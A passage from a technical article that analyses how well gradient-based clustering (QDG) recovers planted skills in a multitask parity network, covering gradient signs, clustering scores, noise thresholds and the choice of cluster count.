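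### Opposite answers give opposing gradients

No term in the bracket can be negative, because the inputs are 0 or 1, ReLU outputs are never below 0, and $d_j$ is squared. The output biases add 2, so the bracket is always positive and the cosine has the same sign as $ss'$. The cosine is therefore positive for two examples with the same answer and negative for two examples with different answers, even if these belong to the same subtask and use the same neurons.

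The hand-built network shows how much this matters:

| Pair of examples | Answers | Cosine | Angular similarity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same subtask, $t=1$ and $t=1$ | same | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| Same subtask, $t=1$ and $t=3$ | same | 0.17 | 0.55 |
| Different subtasks, $t$ at least 1 in both | either | about 0 | 0.50 |
| Same subtask, $t=1$ and $t=2$ | different | −0.23 | 0.43 |
| Same subtask, $t=2$ and $t=3$ | different | −0.40 | 0.37 |

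Examples with $t=2$ and $t=3$ share two active neurons, yet QDG would rate them as less similar than two examples that share none. A training step that makes the network more confident of a 0 on one also pushes it towards a 0 on the other, where the answer is 1. *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* (2026) describes the same kind of opposition in networks that learn to track a changing state, where related examples with different targets can pull the parameters in opposing directions and their gradients may partly cancel when averaged.

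To see what the clustering does with this, take two subtasks, A and B, with equally many examples of each answer. Suppose that examples with the same answer have a cosine of 0.4 within a subtask and 0.1 across subtasks, and that a different answer only flips the sign:

| | A, answer 1 | A, answer 0 | B, answer 1 | B, answer 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, answer 1 | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
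| A, answer 0 | −0.4 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| B, answer 1 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| B, answer 0 | −0.1 | 0.1 | −0.4 | 0.4 |

This table has three eigenvectors that could divide the examples:

- (1, −1, 1, −1), with eigenvalue 1.0, separates answer 1 from answer 0.
- (1, −1, −1, 1), with eigenvalue 0.6, pairs each answer in A with the other answer in B.
- (1, 1, −1, −1), with eigenvalue 0, separates subtask A from subtask B.

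Large eigenvalues of a similarity table correspond to small eigenvalues of the Laplacian, so QDG would use these vectors in the order given. Converting the cosines to angular similarities doesn't change that order. With $k=2$, QDG would therefore divide the examples by answer and mix the two subtasks. The division we want, by subtask, has an eigenvalue no better than that of an uninformative direction.

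The first two vectors together place the four groups at the corners of a square, with the two halves of each subtask at opposite corners. K-means can recover all four groups with $k=4$. With a smaller $k$, it is more likely to merge halves of different subtasks than the two halves of the same subtask. By this argument, the right cluster count for 500 fully learned subtasks is closer to 1,000 than to 500.

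### Halved clusters keep the same slope

Splitting subtasks by answer would spoil a direct comparison between clusters and subtasks. It would not spoil the estimate of the power law. Suppose that the cluster at rank $r$ has size $A r^{-(\alpha+1)}$ and that each cluster splits into two equal halves. The halves of cluster $r$ take ranks $2r-1$ and $2r$. At the new rank $R = 2r$, the size is

$$\frac{A}{2}\left(\frac{R}{2}\right)^{-(\alpha+1)} = 2^{\alpha} A\, R^{-(\alpha+1)}.$$

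Splitting every cluster in half leaves the exponent unchanged. On logarithmic axes the curve only moves up, by a factor of $2^{0.4}$, or about 1.32, in the parity experiment. The perfect clusters in the earlier example had 3,450 members at rank 1 and 137 at rank 10. Halving them would give about 1,725 at rank 2 and 69 at rank 20, so the slope would still be −1.4.

Random task bits make both answers equally likely in every subtask, so the halves should be nearly equal, apart from chance differences in the smallest clusters. Splitting each subtask into $m$ equal parts likewise moves the curve up by a factor of $m^\alpha$. If common subtasks split into more parts than rare ones, the top of the curve would move up more than the bottom, steepening the slope, so a slope flatter than −1.4 would need another explanation.

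### Removing the sign

The simplest remedy is to cluster the gradients of $f$ instead of the gradients of the loss. This is close to the method in *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective*, which also uses the network's output. Clustering the gradients of $f$ needs no further passes through the network, because multiplying each stored loss gradient by $-s$ gives the direction of $\nabla f$. In the hand-built network, the cosine for the pair with $t=2$ and $t=3$ would change from −0.40 to 0.40, well above that of unrelated examples.

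The drawback is higher background similarity. Every cosine becomes positive, so neurons that are active in many subtasks make all their examples look alike, and opposite answers no longer offset this in the totals. The method also requires an obvious pair of answers to compare. Parity has only two, but a language model chooses among thousands of tokens, so the researcher would have to decide which alternative's score to subtract from the correct token's. Using the correct token's score alone avoids this choice but leaves out the competing tokens.

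One could instead take the absolute value of each cosine. In the parity network, this gives exactly the same values as using the gradients of $f$, and it can be applied to an existing similarity matrix without the labels. Absolute cosines also lie between 0 and 1, with 0 for perpendicular gradients, so spectral clustering could use them directly, without the uniform background of 0.5.

Absolute cosines can mislead in networks where a negative cosine reflects more than the label. Two examples' gradients may push a shared parameter in opposite directions because the parameter serves a different purpose in each prediction, and absolute cosines would count that conflict as evidence of a shared skill. They also turn noise into apparent similarity, because the small positive and negative cosines between unrelated examples no longer average out to about zero.

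### Where the argument stops holding

The relation $g=-sq\nabla f$ holds for a two-class network of any depth with this loss, but the bracket may not be positive in deeper networks. There, a neuron in the first hidden layer affects $f$ through later neurons, and a different set of later neurons may be active on each example. The first-layer neuron can then raise $f$ on one example and lower it on another, so $d_j^2$ is replaced by a product of two different numbers, possibly with opposite signs. Gradients could then have a positive cosine for examples with different answers and a negative cosine for examples with the same answer.

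Depth may also change how much the skills overlap. *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (2026) trained a network with three hidden layers of 300 neurons on five rules for binary sequences, then silenced individual weights to see which rules the network performed worse on. Weights in earlier layers tended to support several rules, while those in deeper layers more often supported one or a few. Gradients from later layers might therefore separate skills better. But this network applied all five rules to each input, while each parity input involves only one subtask.

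With more than two classes, the sign $s$ is replaced by a vector: the predicted probabilities minus a vector with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. If the remaining probability is spread evenly over the other $M-1$ classes, the cosine between these vectors for two examples with different answers is $-1/(M-1)$. That is −1 for two classes, −0.11 for ten and almost 0 for 50,000. In practice, the remaining probability is rarely spread evenly. If it all goes to the same third class on both examples, the cosine is +0.5. If it all goes to the other example's correct class each time, the cosine is −1. In language, different answers should therefore usually make gradients less similar without making them point in opposite directions.

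The coding of the inputs also matters. *Provable Multi-Task Representation Learning by Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2023) studies a version of multitask parity whose bits are −1 and +1. If we recode the 100 task bits this way and leave the control bits at 0 and 1, $x\cdot x'$ averages 1 within a subtask and 0 across subtasks, with a standard deviation of 10. The factor $x\cdot x'+1$ is then negative for about 46% of pairs from different subtasks and 38% of pairs from the same one. We could no longer tell from the sign of the cosine whether two examples have the same answer, because the sign would depend heavily on chance agreement among irrelevant bits.

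## What the parity experiment recovered

Michaud and colleagues ran QDG on a parity network to test how well it measures a known power law. The slope they had estimated from a language model's clusters differed somewhat from the theory's prediction, and they suspected that the method was part of the reason.

They trained a network with one hidden layer of 500 ReLU neurons on the version of the task described earlier, with 500 subtasks, 100 task bits, subsets of three bits and $\alpha = 0.4$. (One version of their paper lists two output units, which matches the assumption in the calculation above.) They then drew inputs from the same Zipf distribution and kept 10,000 on which the network's loss was close to zero. They computed the gradient over all parameters for each of these inputs and clustered the gradients as they had for the language model.

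They first sorted the similarity matrix by true subtask rather than by cluster. Two examples of the same subtask had, on average, a higher angular similarity than two examples of different subtasks, and the pattern was clearly visible in the matrix. The gradients therefore contain information about the subtasks.

The cluster sizes matched the planted frequencies less well. The envelope of the rank-frequency curves should have had a slope of −1.4, but Michaud and colleagues measured about −1.1. That gap is larger than the error of about 0.2 in their simulation with artificial gradients. It has a large effect on the theory's predictions because they depend on $\alpha$, the steepness of the slope minus one. A slope of −1.1 implies an $\alpha$ of 0.1, a quarter of the true value. With an $\alpha$ of 0.1, a network that learned ten times as many quanta would keep 79% of its excess loss instead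 of 40%.

### What the similarity matrix can show

The higher average similarity within subtasks is weaker evidence than it seems, because a few subtasks dominate the average. The most common subtask makes up about 35% of the examples, and the ten most common make up about 74%. The hundredth most common has around five examples, so its block takes up five of the matrix's 10,000 rows, or half a pixel in a picture 1,000 pixels wide. We can therefore learn about the common subtasks from a clear pattern in the picture, but almost nothing about the several hundred others.

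The result is compatible with the earlier prediction that opposite answers give opposing gradients, but it doesn't test that prediction. The positive and negative cosines within a subtask cancel only partly, because examples with different answers tend to activate different neurons. In the hand-built network with three neurons per subtask, the average cosine is about 0.08 within a subtask and 0.02 between subtasks. Sorting the examples within each subtask by answer would test the prediction directly. If it is right, each block of the matrix should split into four smaller ones, with high similarities in the two on the diagonal and low similarities in the other two.

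### The missing recovery rate

Michaud and colleagues don't report how many of the 500 subtasks QDG found or how well the clusters agreed with the labels, although they had both the clusters and the labels. They were studying the slope, for which they needed only the cluster sizes.

No published replication appears to give the number. Marks and colleagues applied their variants of QDG to a language model, where there are no labels to compare with. Minniti and colleagues extended the parity task, but used it to study the order of learning. To recover quanta, they looked at how a network that turns numerals into English number names changed from one training checkpoint to the next.

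The best-known test of QDG on planted skills doesn't show whether QDG recovers them. A slope can't measure recovery because it depends only on how many examples each cluster has. Randomly shuffling all 10,000 examples among the clusters, while keeping the cluster sizes the same, would give exactly the same slope.

### How many examples each subtask has

Before choosing a score, we need to know how much there was to find. The expected number of examples from subtask $i$ in a sample of 10,000 is

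$$n_i = 10{,}000\,\frac{i^{-1.4}}{\sum_{j=1}^{500} j^{-1.4}} \approx 3{,}451\, i^{-1.4},$$

since the sum in the denominator is about 2.90. The number of pairs that a subtask contributes grows roughly with the square of $n_i$, so the pairs are distributed even more unevenly than the examples:

| Rank of subtask | Expected examples | Share of all same-subtask pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3,451 | 80% |
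| 2 | 1,308 | 12% |
| 10 | 137 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 5.5 | 0.0002% |
| 337 | 1.0 | less than 0.00001% |
| 500 | 0.6 | less than 0.00001% |

From about rank 337 on, the expected number of examples per subtask is below one. By chance, some of these subtasks would still appear and some slightly more common ones would not. If we treat the counts as Poisson variables, we expect about 383 of the 500 subtasks to appear at least once and about 118 to appear exactly once. A single example can't form a group, so even with perfect gradients, any clustering method could recover only about 265 subtasks as groups.

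The loss filter lowers this number further because it keeps only examples the network has solved. Michaud and colleagues don't say how many subtasks this network had solved. The exponent of −0.81 that they measured in their scaling experiments implies that the rarest subtask takes about 1,150 times as many steps to learn as the most common one. Those experiments ran for 200,000 steps. To learn the rarest subtask in that time, a network would have had to learn the most common one within about 170 steps, so some of the rare subtasks were probably missing from the examples.

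The filter has little effect on the common subtasks. Even if the network had learned only the 100 most common subtasks, the expected count at rank 1 would rise from 3,451 to about 3,690, and the slope would not change. The filter would remove a disproportionate number of samples from partly learned subtasks, which are mostly rare, and this would make the curve steeper. The filter is therefore unlikely to be why the slope came out too flat.

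### Three ways to score a clustering

Purity, the simplest score, is the share of all examples whose subtask matches the most common subtask in their cluster. *Clustering-Based Balanced Sampling and Allocation with Data Parallelism for High-Performance Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses this kind of score.

That paper used gradients to sort programming instructions into four clusters. The researchers read 400 of the instructions and found that 328 (82%) fitted the main category of their cluster. They named the categories after looking at the clusters, which makes a high score easier to get than with labels fixed in advance. A more basic weakness of purity is that it never penalises splitting, so it is perfect when every example has its own cluster.

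The adjusted Rand index looks at pairs of examples. The plain Rand index, as *Hierarchical Bias-Driven Stratification for Interpretable Causal Effect Estimation* (2024) defines it, is the share of pairs on which two groupings agree, either by putting both examples together or by keeping them apart. In the parity sample, about 85% of pairs come from different subtasks, so a clustering that keeps every example apart would already score 0.85. The adjusted version corrects for agreement by chance. Let $P_s$ be the number of pairs with the same subtask, $P_c$ the number in the same cluster, $P_b$ the number for which both are true, and $P$ the number of all pairs. Then

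$$\mathrm{ARI} = \frac{P_b - E}{\tfrac12(P_s+P_c) - E}, \qquad E = \frac{P_s P_c}{P}.$$

Here $E$ is the expected value of $P_b$ when the examples are shuffled among clusters of the same sizes. A perfect match scores 1 and a random one scores about 0. Goodfire, an interpretability company, used this index to compare ways of grouping the parts of a network rather than examples. At the true number of clusters, the best method averaged 0.99 over 20 trained models, while methods based on output gradients scored close to chance.

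A best-match F1 treats each subtask separately. For a subtask with $n$ examples and a cluster with $m$, of which $o$ are in both, precision is $o/m$ and recall is $o/n$. F1 is their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2o}{n+m}.$$

Each subtask's score is the F1 of the cluster that fits it best. If a subtask has 40 examples and its best cluster has 50, of which 30 belong to the subtask, precision is 0.6, recall is 0.75 and F1 is 0.67. Averaging over subtasks gives the rare ones the same weight as the common ones. *Mode-Conditioning Unlocks Superior Test-Time Scaling* (2025) also uses F1 to score gradient clusters, and reports 98.7% for clusters meant to recover which teacher model produced each training example.

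F1 also gives a natural recovery rate, the share of subtasks whose best-matching cluster scores above some threshold. With a threshold above 2/3, a subtask must supply more than half of the cluster's examples to pass, so no two subtasks can pass with the same cluster.

### How a good score can hide missing skills

Some invented clusterings of the parity sample show how much these scores can differ. The last column averages the best-match F1 over the 100 most common subtasks, because F1 means little for a subtask with one or two examples.

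| Clustering | Purity | ARI | Mean F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ten commonest subtasks exactly right, all others in one cluster | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.11 |
| Every subtask split in two by answer | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Every example in its own cluster | 1.00 | 0 | 0.15 |
| All examples in one cluster | 0.35 | 0 | 0.02 |

The clustering in the first row finds only ten of the 500 subtasks but gets an adjusted Rand index of 0.77. The index is high despite its correction for chance because about 80% of same-subtask pairs come from the most common subtask and more than 99% from the ten most common, so the clustering of the other 490 barely affects it. When the 20 most common subtasks are clustered correctly and the rest are still lumped together, the index rises to 0.88.

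The clustering in the second row never mixes two subtasks, and someone looking through its clusters would find every skill that occurs in the sample. For a method meant to list skills, this clustering should rank above the one that missed 490 subtasks. The adjusted Rand index ranks it lower because splitting the most common subtask in half separates about three million pairs of samples.

Clusters split by answer would also fail a recovery threshold above 2/3, because a cluster containing half of a large subtask has an F1 of 2/3. One can handle this by scoring the clusters against both the 500 subtasks and the 1,000 combinations of subtask and answer. A much higher score against the combinations would mean that QDG had found the subtasks and then divided them by answer.

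Someone rerunning the experiment would also have to choose a cluster count, and "the true number" is ambiguous. It could be 500, the roughly 383 subtasks in the sample, the smaller number that the network has solved, or up to twice any of these if subtasks split into separate clusters by answer. It would be safest to report the scores for the whole range of $k$ that the envelope covers.

### What could flatten the slope

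Chance explains part of the gap. Even perfect clusters would not lie exactly on the line, because the rank-frequency curve sorts subtasks by their observed counts. Rare subtasks that happen to be overrepresented move ahead of the others and lift the tail. In the sample above, clusters with two examples would occupy about ranks 192 to 265, whereas the planted curve falls to two at rank 205. The slope measured from rank 10 would be between −1.3 and −1.4, depending on which rank within a run of equal counts is used as the endpoint. This leaves a gap of at least 0.2 unexplained.

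Splitting every subtask into the same number of clusters can't explain the difference in slope, since it leaves the slope unchanged. Uneven splitting is harder to rule out, because if one very large subtask splits, the effect on the slope depends on the range of ranks used. Suppose the most common subtask splits into 25 clusters of 138 examples each. These would form a flat stretch from rank 9 to rank 33, after which the curve would fall steeply. The slope would be about −1.28 between ranks 10 and 124, but about −2.5 between ranks 34 and 124.

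Merging rare subtasks raises the tail more directly. About 647 of the 10,000 examples should come from the 400 subtasks beyond rank 100. If QDG merged them into 40 clusters of about 16 examples each, these clusters would rank just below the 46th subtask and push later subtasks down the list. The slope between ranks 10 and 140 would then be −1.22. Some merging is unavoidable whenever $k$ is smaller than the number of subtasks in the sample.

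Noise in the gradients can have the same effect without merging or splitting any whole subtask, because some examples may end up closer to the wrong group. Common subtasks lose more examples this way, and a few strays enlarge a small cluster considerably. Suppose there is one cluster per subtask and a random 10% of all examples is spread evenly over the 500 clusters. Each cluster gains two examples, and the slope between ranks 10 and 100 flattens from −1.4 to −1.26. With 20% it flattens to −1.13, very close to the measured value.

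This last calculation is only an illustration, since real errors would not spread evenly. But it shows that a clustering with four out of five examples in the right place could produce the slope that Michaud and colleagues found. A much worse clustering that merged hundreds of rare subtasks could also produce it, as could some combination of the two. Neither the slope nor the average similarity, which depends almost entirely on the ten most common subtasks, can distinguish these cases. The data in this experiment divided exactly into skills, so the lack of a clean division can't explain why QDG missed the slope.

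A table with one row per subtask and one column per cluster would help a lot in identifying the cause. Splitting would appear as several pure clusters in one row, merging as many small subtasks in one column, and noise as examples scattered thinly across the table. One could also check whether each example's most similar neighbours come from the same subtask. If they do and the clusters are still mixed, the gradients are good enough and the clustering step is at fault. If they don't, no choice of $k$ will help much, and one would have to examine the network to see whether it uses the same neurons for different subtasks.

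## How cluster count and noise distort the result

The flattened slope on parity could come from noisy gradients, a poor choice of $k$, or both. Choosing $k$ is awkward because the user has to supply the number of skills, which is one of the things the method is meant to discover. To see how much the two problems matter, Michaud and colleagues ran a simulation in which they planted the groups and controlled the noise.

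### Too few clusters and too many

A small example shows what a wrong $k$ does. Suppose a network has five skills, used by 60, 30, 20, 15 and 12 examples. These sizes lie on a line of slope −1. Suppose also that examples of the same skill have identical gradients and that different skills have perpendicular ones. Working through QDG's eigenvectors by hand for small $k$ gives these clusters:

| $k$ | Cluster sizes | Slope from first to last rank |
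| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 60, 47, 30 | −0.63 |
| 4 | 60, 30, 27, 20 | −0.79 |
| 5 | 60, 30, 20, 15, 12 | −1.00 |
| 6 | 30, 30, 30, 20, 15, 12 | −0.51 |

When $k$ is too small, the rare skills are the first to lose their own clusters. The leading eigenvectors mark the largest groups, so the three rarest skills end up together in a cluster of 47. For $k$ too large, the last row assumes that the largest group splits in half. K-means typically does this when the gradients are a little noisy, because halving a large group shortens the most distances. Both mistakes flatten the curve here, since merging rare skills raises the tail and splitting the largest group lowers the top.

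K-means can make both mistakes even with the right $k$. *Imbalanced Data Clustering using Equilibrium K-Means* (2024) describes a "uniform effect", in which the algorithm tends to return clusters of similar size even when the true groups differ greatly in size. According to *Hearing Lips in Noise* (2023), the centres of small groups gradually drift into large ones. *Expectation Distance-based Distributional Clustering for Noise-Robustness* (2021) gives an example with 3,000 two-dimensional points in groups of 2,000, 500 and 500. The three groups are easy to see in a plot, but ordinary k-means reached an accuracy of only 0.73.

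Spectral clustering partly corrects for this. An eigenvector that marks a group of $n$ examples gives each of them an entry of about $1/\sqrt{n}$, so small groups lie farther from the origin, and merging two of them raises the k-means error about as much as merging two large ones. This only helps if an eigenvector marks the group. In a simulation with 200 points in three groups, *Individual-heterogeneous sub-Gaussian Mixture Models* (2026) found that spectral clustering with normalised rows recovered every label once a balance setting reached 0.2, where 1 means equal sizes, but not at 0.1. Skill frequencies that follow a power law are far more uneven than these group sizes.

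### A simulation with 1,000 planted groups

Michaud and colleagues planted 1,000 groups and gave group $i$

$$n_i = \left\lfloor \frac{1000}{i^{s}} \right\rfloor$$

examples, where the brackets mean rounding down. They call the exponent $\alpha$, but it is the steepness of the rank-frequency curve itself, which is $\alpha+1$ in the quantization model, so we write it as $s$ here.

They replaced gradients with random vectors. Each group has a centre whose $d$ coordinates come from a standard normal distribution, and each example is its group's centre plus independent normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every coordinate. The similarity of two examples is one plus their cosine, which ranges from 0 to 2 and is about 1 for unrelated pairs. This produces the same kind of uniform background as QDG's angular similarity.

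The experiment with $s = 1$ covered every combination of dimension (30, 100 or 1,000), noise level (0, 0.5 or 2) and cluster count $k$ (100, 200 or 500). At this $s$, the 7,069 examples fall into 1,000 planted groups, so every $k$ was below the planted number. Half of the groups, those from rank 501 on, have a single member, so at most 500 could be found as groups of two or more.

The aim was to find settings that produce curves resembling the language model's, which sag in the middle and drop suddenly at the last ranks. The combination of 1,000 dimensions and a noise of 2 came closest, and its curve for $k = 200$ had both features. Since the planted sizes followed a power law exactly, apart from rounding, a curve that isn't straight is not enough to reject a power law. But the resemblance is weak evidence that real gradients are this noisy, because other kinds of error might bend the curves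 in the same way.

### How far off the slope can be

In the simulation, the slope of a single curve depended on $k$ and on the range of ranks used for the fit. The envelope of many curves was steadier over a fairly wide range. In the five-skill example, taking the largest cluster at each rank across the four rows of the table gives sizes of 60, 47, 30, 20, 15 and 12, with a slope of −0.90. This is closer to −1 than the slope for any of the three wrong values of $k$, but it is still too flat because splitting the largest group at $k = 6$ moves the smallest skill from rank 5 to rank 6.

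Michaud and colleagues then fixed the dimension at 1,000 and the noise at 2, and varied $s$ from 0.8 to 1.5 in steps of 0.1. Steeper planted curves clearly tended to give steeper envelopes, but estimates of $s$ read directly off the envelope were off by about 0.2.

That is a large error for this theory. A measured slope of −1.2 could reflect a true slope anywhere from −1.0 to −1.4, and so an $\alpha$ from 0 to 0.4. The language model's loss curve implies an $\alpha$ of 0.083, and the error is more than twice that.

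Along with the slope, the sweep also changed the number of examples and the number of non-empty groups. At $s = 0.8$ there are about 15,000 examples, and all 1,000 groups have at least three. At $s = 1.5$ there are about 2,400 examples, and rounding down leaves only 100 non-empty groups, so a $k$ of 200 would force the algorithm to split groups. Because these conditions differ so much, the measured error is only a rough guide.

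The simulation is probably also optimistic, because its noise is equally strong in every direction, every example belongs to one group, and no two members of a group have systematically opposing gradients, whereas parity inputs with different answers should. Michaud and colleagues give an uncertainty of "at least 0.2" for language, and the envelope slope on parity was off by about 0.3.

### What noise does to a pair of examples

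The noise level translates directly into a cosine. Take two examples from the same group, $x = m + \sigma z$ and $x' = m + \sigma z'$, where $m$ is the centre and $z$ and $z'$ are independent noise. The noise terms in $x\cdot x'$ average out, which leaves about $d$, the squared length of the centre. The squared length of each example is about $d(1+\sigma^2)$. So

$$\cos(x, x') \approx \frac{d}{d(1+\sigma^2)} = \frac{1}{1+\sigma^2}.$$

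The cosine within a group is therefore about 0.8 at a noise of 0.5 and 0.2 at a noise of 2. The cosine between groups averages 0 and varies by chance by about $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is 0.18 in 30 dimensions, 0.10 in 100 and 0.03 in 1,000.

A cosine of 0.2 between two gradients is barely distinguishable from chance in 30 dimensions but more than six standard deviations above it in 1,000. Even in 1,000 dimensions, a small group can be hard to cluster, because an eigenvector combines thousands of examples at once and the group has to stand out against the noise in all of them.

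### The smallest visible group

Random-matrix theory gives an estimate of how large a group must be. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, consider data that are pure noise except for some extra variance along one direction. Let $\beta$ be the ratio of this extra variance to the noise variance. With $N$ examples in $d$ dimensions, the direction produces an eigenvalue outside the range of the noise only if

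$$\beta > \sqrt{d/N}.$$

Below this threshold, the leading eigenvector has essentially nothing to do with the true direction, in the limit of large matrices.

To apply this to the simulation, we need the extra variance that a group creates. A share $n_i/N$ of the examples lies around a centre with squared length $d$, which adds a variance of about $d\,n_i/N$ along the centre's direction. Dividing by the noise variance gives $\beta = d\,n_i/(N\sigma^2)$, and the condition becomes

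$$n_i > \sigma^2\sqrt{N/d}.$$

For $N = 7{,}069$, $d = 1{,}000$ and $\sigma = 2$, the right-hand side is 10.6, so a group needs about 11 examples. Only the 90 largest of the 1,000 planted groups are that big, but they contain 71% of the examples. At $\sigma = 0.5$ the threshold is below one example, so group size would hardly matter.

Groups just above the threshold are still blurred. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, derive how well an eigenvector matches the true pattern. With $c = d/N$, the squared overlap with the list of a group's members is

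$$1 - \frac{c+\beta}{\beta(\beta+1)},$$

which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for none. For the simulation's high-noise setting, this gives:

| Rank of group | Examples | Squared overlap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.77 |
| 20 | 50 | 0.61 |
| 50 | 20 | 0.30 |
| 91 and beyond | 10 or fewer | 0 |

If only about 90 groups are visible, a run with $k = 200$ has to form clusters using more than 100 eigenvectors that contain mostly noise. This may explain some of the odd shape of the curves.

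These numbers are estimates, because the theory assumes large matrices, independent Gaussian noise of equal strength, and a small fixed number of planted directions, whereas the simulation has 1,000 groups in 1,000 dimensions. The theory also describes the eigenvectors of the plain inner products, while spectral clustering uses a normalised Laplacian. This difference may not matter much, since *Kernel spectral clustering of large dimensional data* (2015) finds isolated eigenvalues for nonlinear similarity measures too. For real gradients, $d$ would have to be the number of directions over which the noise spreads, which may be far smaller than the number of parameters.

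The threshold limits this use of eigenvectors, not the information in the data. Banks, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Information-theoretic bounds and phase transitions in clustering, sparse PCA, and submatrix localization*, obtain the same kind of threshold for Gaussian clusters of equal size. They prove that with many clusters, the structure can be detectable in principle even where the eigenvalues do not reveal it, and conjecture that finding the clusters would then take too much computation. *Phase transitions and optimal algorithms in high-dimensional Gaussian mixture clustering* (2016) puts the start of this gap between what is detectable and what is feasible to compute at more than $4 + 2\sqrt{N/d}$ clusters, or ten or more at the simulation's ratio of examples to dimensions.

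The small groups in the simulation are an easier case, because individual pairs from the same group are easy to distinguish from pairs from different groups. A cutoff at a cosine of 0.15 would keep about 95% of the same-group pairs and only about 25 of the 24 million different-group pairs. Connecting each example only to its nearest neighbours, as von Luxburg recommends, would make use of this difference, which a fully connected graph obscures.

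More data also helps. *Lecture notes on random matrix theory* (2026) expresses the threshold as a critical number of samples, below which the leading direction contains no information about the true one. With four times as many examples from the same distribution, every group is four times as large but the threshold only doubles. At $s = 1$, about 180 groups would then be visible instead of 90, but there would be 16 times as many pairs to compare.

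### Choosing $k$, or avoiding the choice

Spectral clustering "is not advised when using many clusters", according to pybpdl's *Spectral Clustering* documentation, which repeats scikit-learn's guide. QDG uses hundreds of clusters. The usual ways of choosing $k$ also mostly assume a few groups of similar size.

Von Luxburg cautions that the eigengap heuristic becomes ambiguous when clusters are noisy or overlap, but it fails on power-law cluster sizes even without noise. If the groups are perfectly separate, the eigenvalues of the cosine matrix are the group sizes: 1,000, 500, 333, 250 and so on. The largest gap follows the first eigenvalue, so the heuristic would select a single cluster however many groups there are. *A Tighter Analysis of Spectral Clustering, and Beyond* (2022) gives the heuristic some theoretical support, but only for clusters of almost equal size. *On Learning the Structure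 of Clusters in Graphs* (2022) leaves open whether such a guarantee extends to arbitrary sizes. *An Automated Spectral Clustering for Multi-scale Data* (2019) proposes searching for gaps repeatedly instead of relying on a single one, which may help with this problem.

It is better to count the eigenvalues that exceed the noise. Bandeira and colleagues consider the simple version of this count often too crude for real data, where the noise may be uneven or have an unknown distribution, and they describe a permutation method that estimates the noise from the data. For gradients, one would shuffle each parameter's entries among the examples, which destroys the groups, and then count the original eigenvalues that exceed the largest shuffled one. This works for groups of uneven size, but it counts only the skills visible above the noise, so in the high-noise simulation the count should be near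 90 rather than 1,000.

The silhouette score compares each example's average distance to its own cluster, $a$, with its average distance to the nearest other cluster, $b$. The score is $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$, and the user picks the $k$ with the highest average. The score assumes compact, well-separated clusters. With one minus the cosine as the distance, even a perfect cluster in the high-noise simulation scores only $(1-0.8)/1 = 0.2$. The average also gives common skills most of the weight. Splitting the largest group in half would lower it by about 0.028, while merging all 167 groups of two would lower it by only 0.009.

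Another approach is to repeat the clustering on random subsamples and choose the $k$ whose results agree best, assuming that real groups reappear and accidental ones do not. Common skills should reappear, but rare ones may not, because a random half of the data contains both members of a group of two only a quarter of the time. A very coarse clustering can also be perfectly stable while missing most skills. Reporting how often each cluster reappears would be more informative than giving one stability score per $k$.

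Density-based clustering does not require the user to choose $k$. It links examples that lie close together, treats connected dense regions as clusters and leaves isolated examples unlabelled. The user must instead choose a distance cutoff and a minimum number of neighbours. The method suits power-law sizes because it can recover a rare skill as long as the skill's few examples are close enough to one another. It assumes that one cutoff works for all skills. That holds in the simulation, where every group has the same noise, but a network may use some skills in much more varied ways than others. The minimum number of neighbours also matters because a few false links can join two large groups.

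One can also choose $k$ too large on purpose and merge clusters afterwards. *Clustering of imbalanced high-dimensional media data* (2017) does this to avoid the uniform effect, because many small clusters are more likely to be pure. For parity, this would suit subtasks that split by answer, provided that the merging rule treated opposing gradients as related. The method requires choosing when to stop merging instead of choosing $k$, and merging can't separate skills that the first step has already mixed.

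Finally, one can keep the results for many values of $k$, as the envelope does. Pérez-Reche (2026), in *The elbow statistic*, tests for significant cluster structure over a range of resolutions instead of selecting one best partition. Bioconductor's *Clustering*, a guide for biologists who group cells by gene activity, compares the cluster count to a microscope's magnification and describes questions about the "true" number as usually meaningless. That view is sensible for exploring data, and common and rare skills may well need different values of $k$. It is harder to reconcile with the quantization hypothesis, under which skills are discrete and can be counted. If a cluster appears at $k = 200$ and splits into three at $k = 500$, someone who wants a list of quanta still has to decide whether the cluster represents one skill or three.

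## Other labelled tests of grouping examples by model behaviour

Several teams have grouped examples by a signal from a model and compared the groups with existing labels. These tests come closer to measuring recovery than the parity slope does, but they involve far fewer groups, and in some of them the text alone could be enough to infer the labels.

### Losses over the course of training

In *Skill-it! A Data-Driven Skills Framework for Understanding and Training Language Models*, Chen, Roberts and colleagues (2023) used an artificial reasoning task called LEGO. Each example gives five statements in shuffled order, such as "c = b, a = 1, e = d, b = not a, d = not c", and asks for the value of one letter. These statements form a chain from *a* to *e*, with the values 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. The skill is the requested letter's position in the chain, so there are five skills. Finding *a* requires one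 statement, and finding *e* requires all five.

One study trained a small language model ten times and measured its loss on 500 test examples, 100 per skill, at 120 points in each run, giving each example a list of 1,200 losses. Examples of the same skill should become easier at the same points in training. K-means on these lists recovered the skills with 61.0% accuracy. K-means on embeddings, which are vectors that represent a text, reached 38.4% with the trained model's embeddings and 24% to 25% with three others. Random groups would score about 24% if each cluster is matched to a skill as favourably as possible, so those three embeddings did no better than chance.

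The design favoured the losses because each of the ten runs used a different random mixture of the five skills. A run with many examples of one skill lowers the loss on all test examples of that skill, so the losses contained information that came from the labels. Nobody could vary the mixture this way for text whose skills are unknown.

The best embeddings came from a model trained for 6,000 steps with random sampling. In what appears to be the same setting, Chen and colleagues measured 100% accuracy on the first skill but only 48% to 58% on the other four, where guessing gives 50%. We can't expect embeddings to separate skills the model hasn't learned. A clustering that isolated the first skill perfectly and grouped the rest at random would already score about 43%.

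The result shows that learning histories can partly reveal skills when the experimenter varies the training data by skill. The experiment doesn't test gradients, and the method needs many checkpoints from several training runs, while QDG needs one finished network.

### Losses under small changes to the parameters

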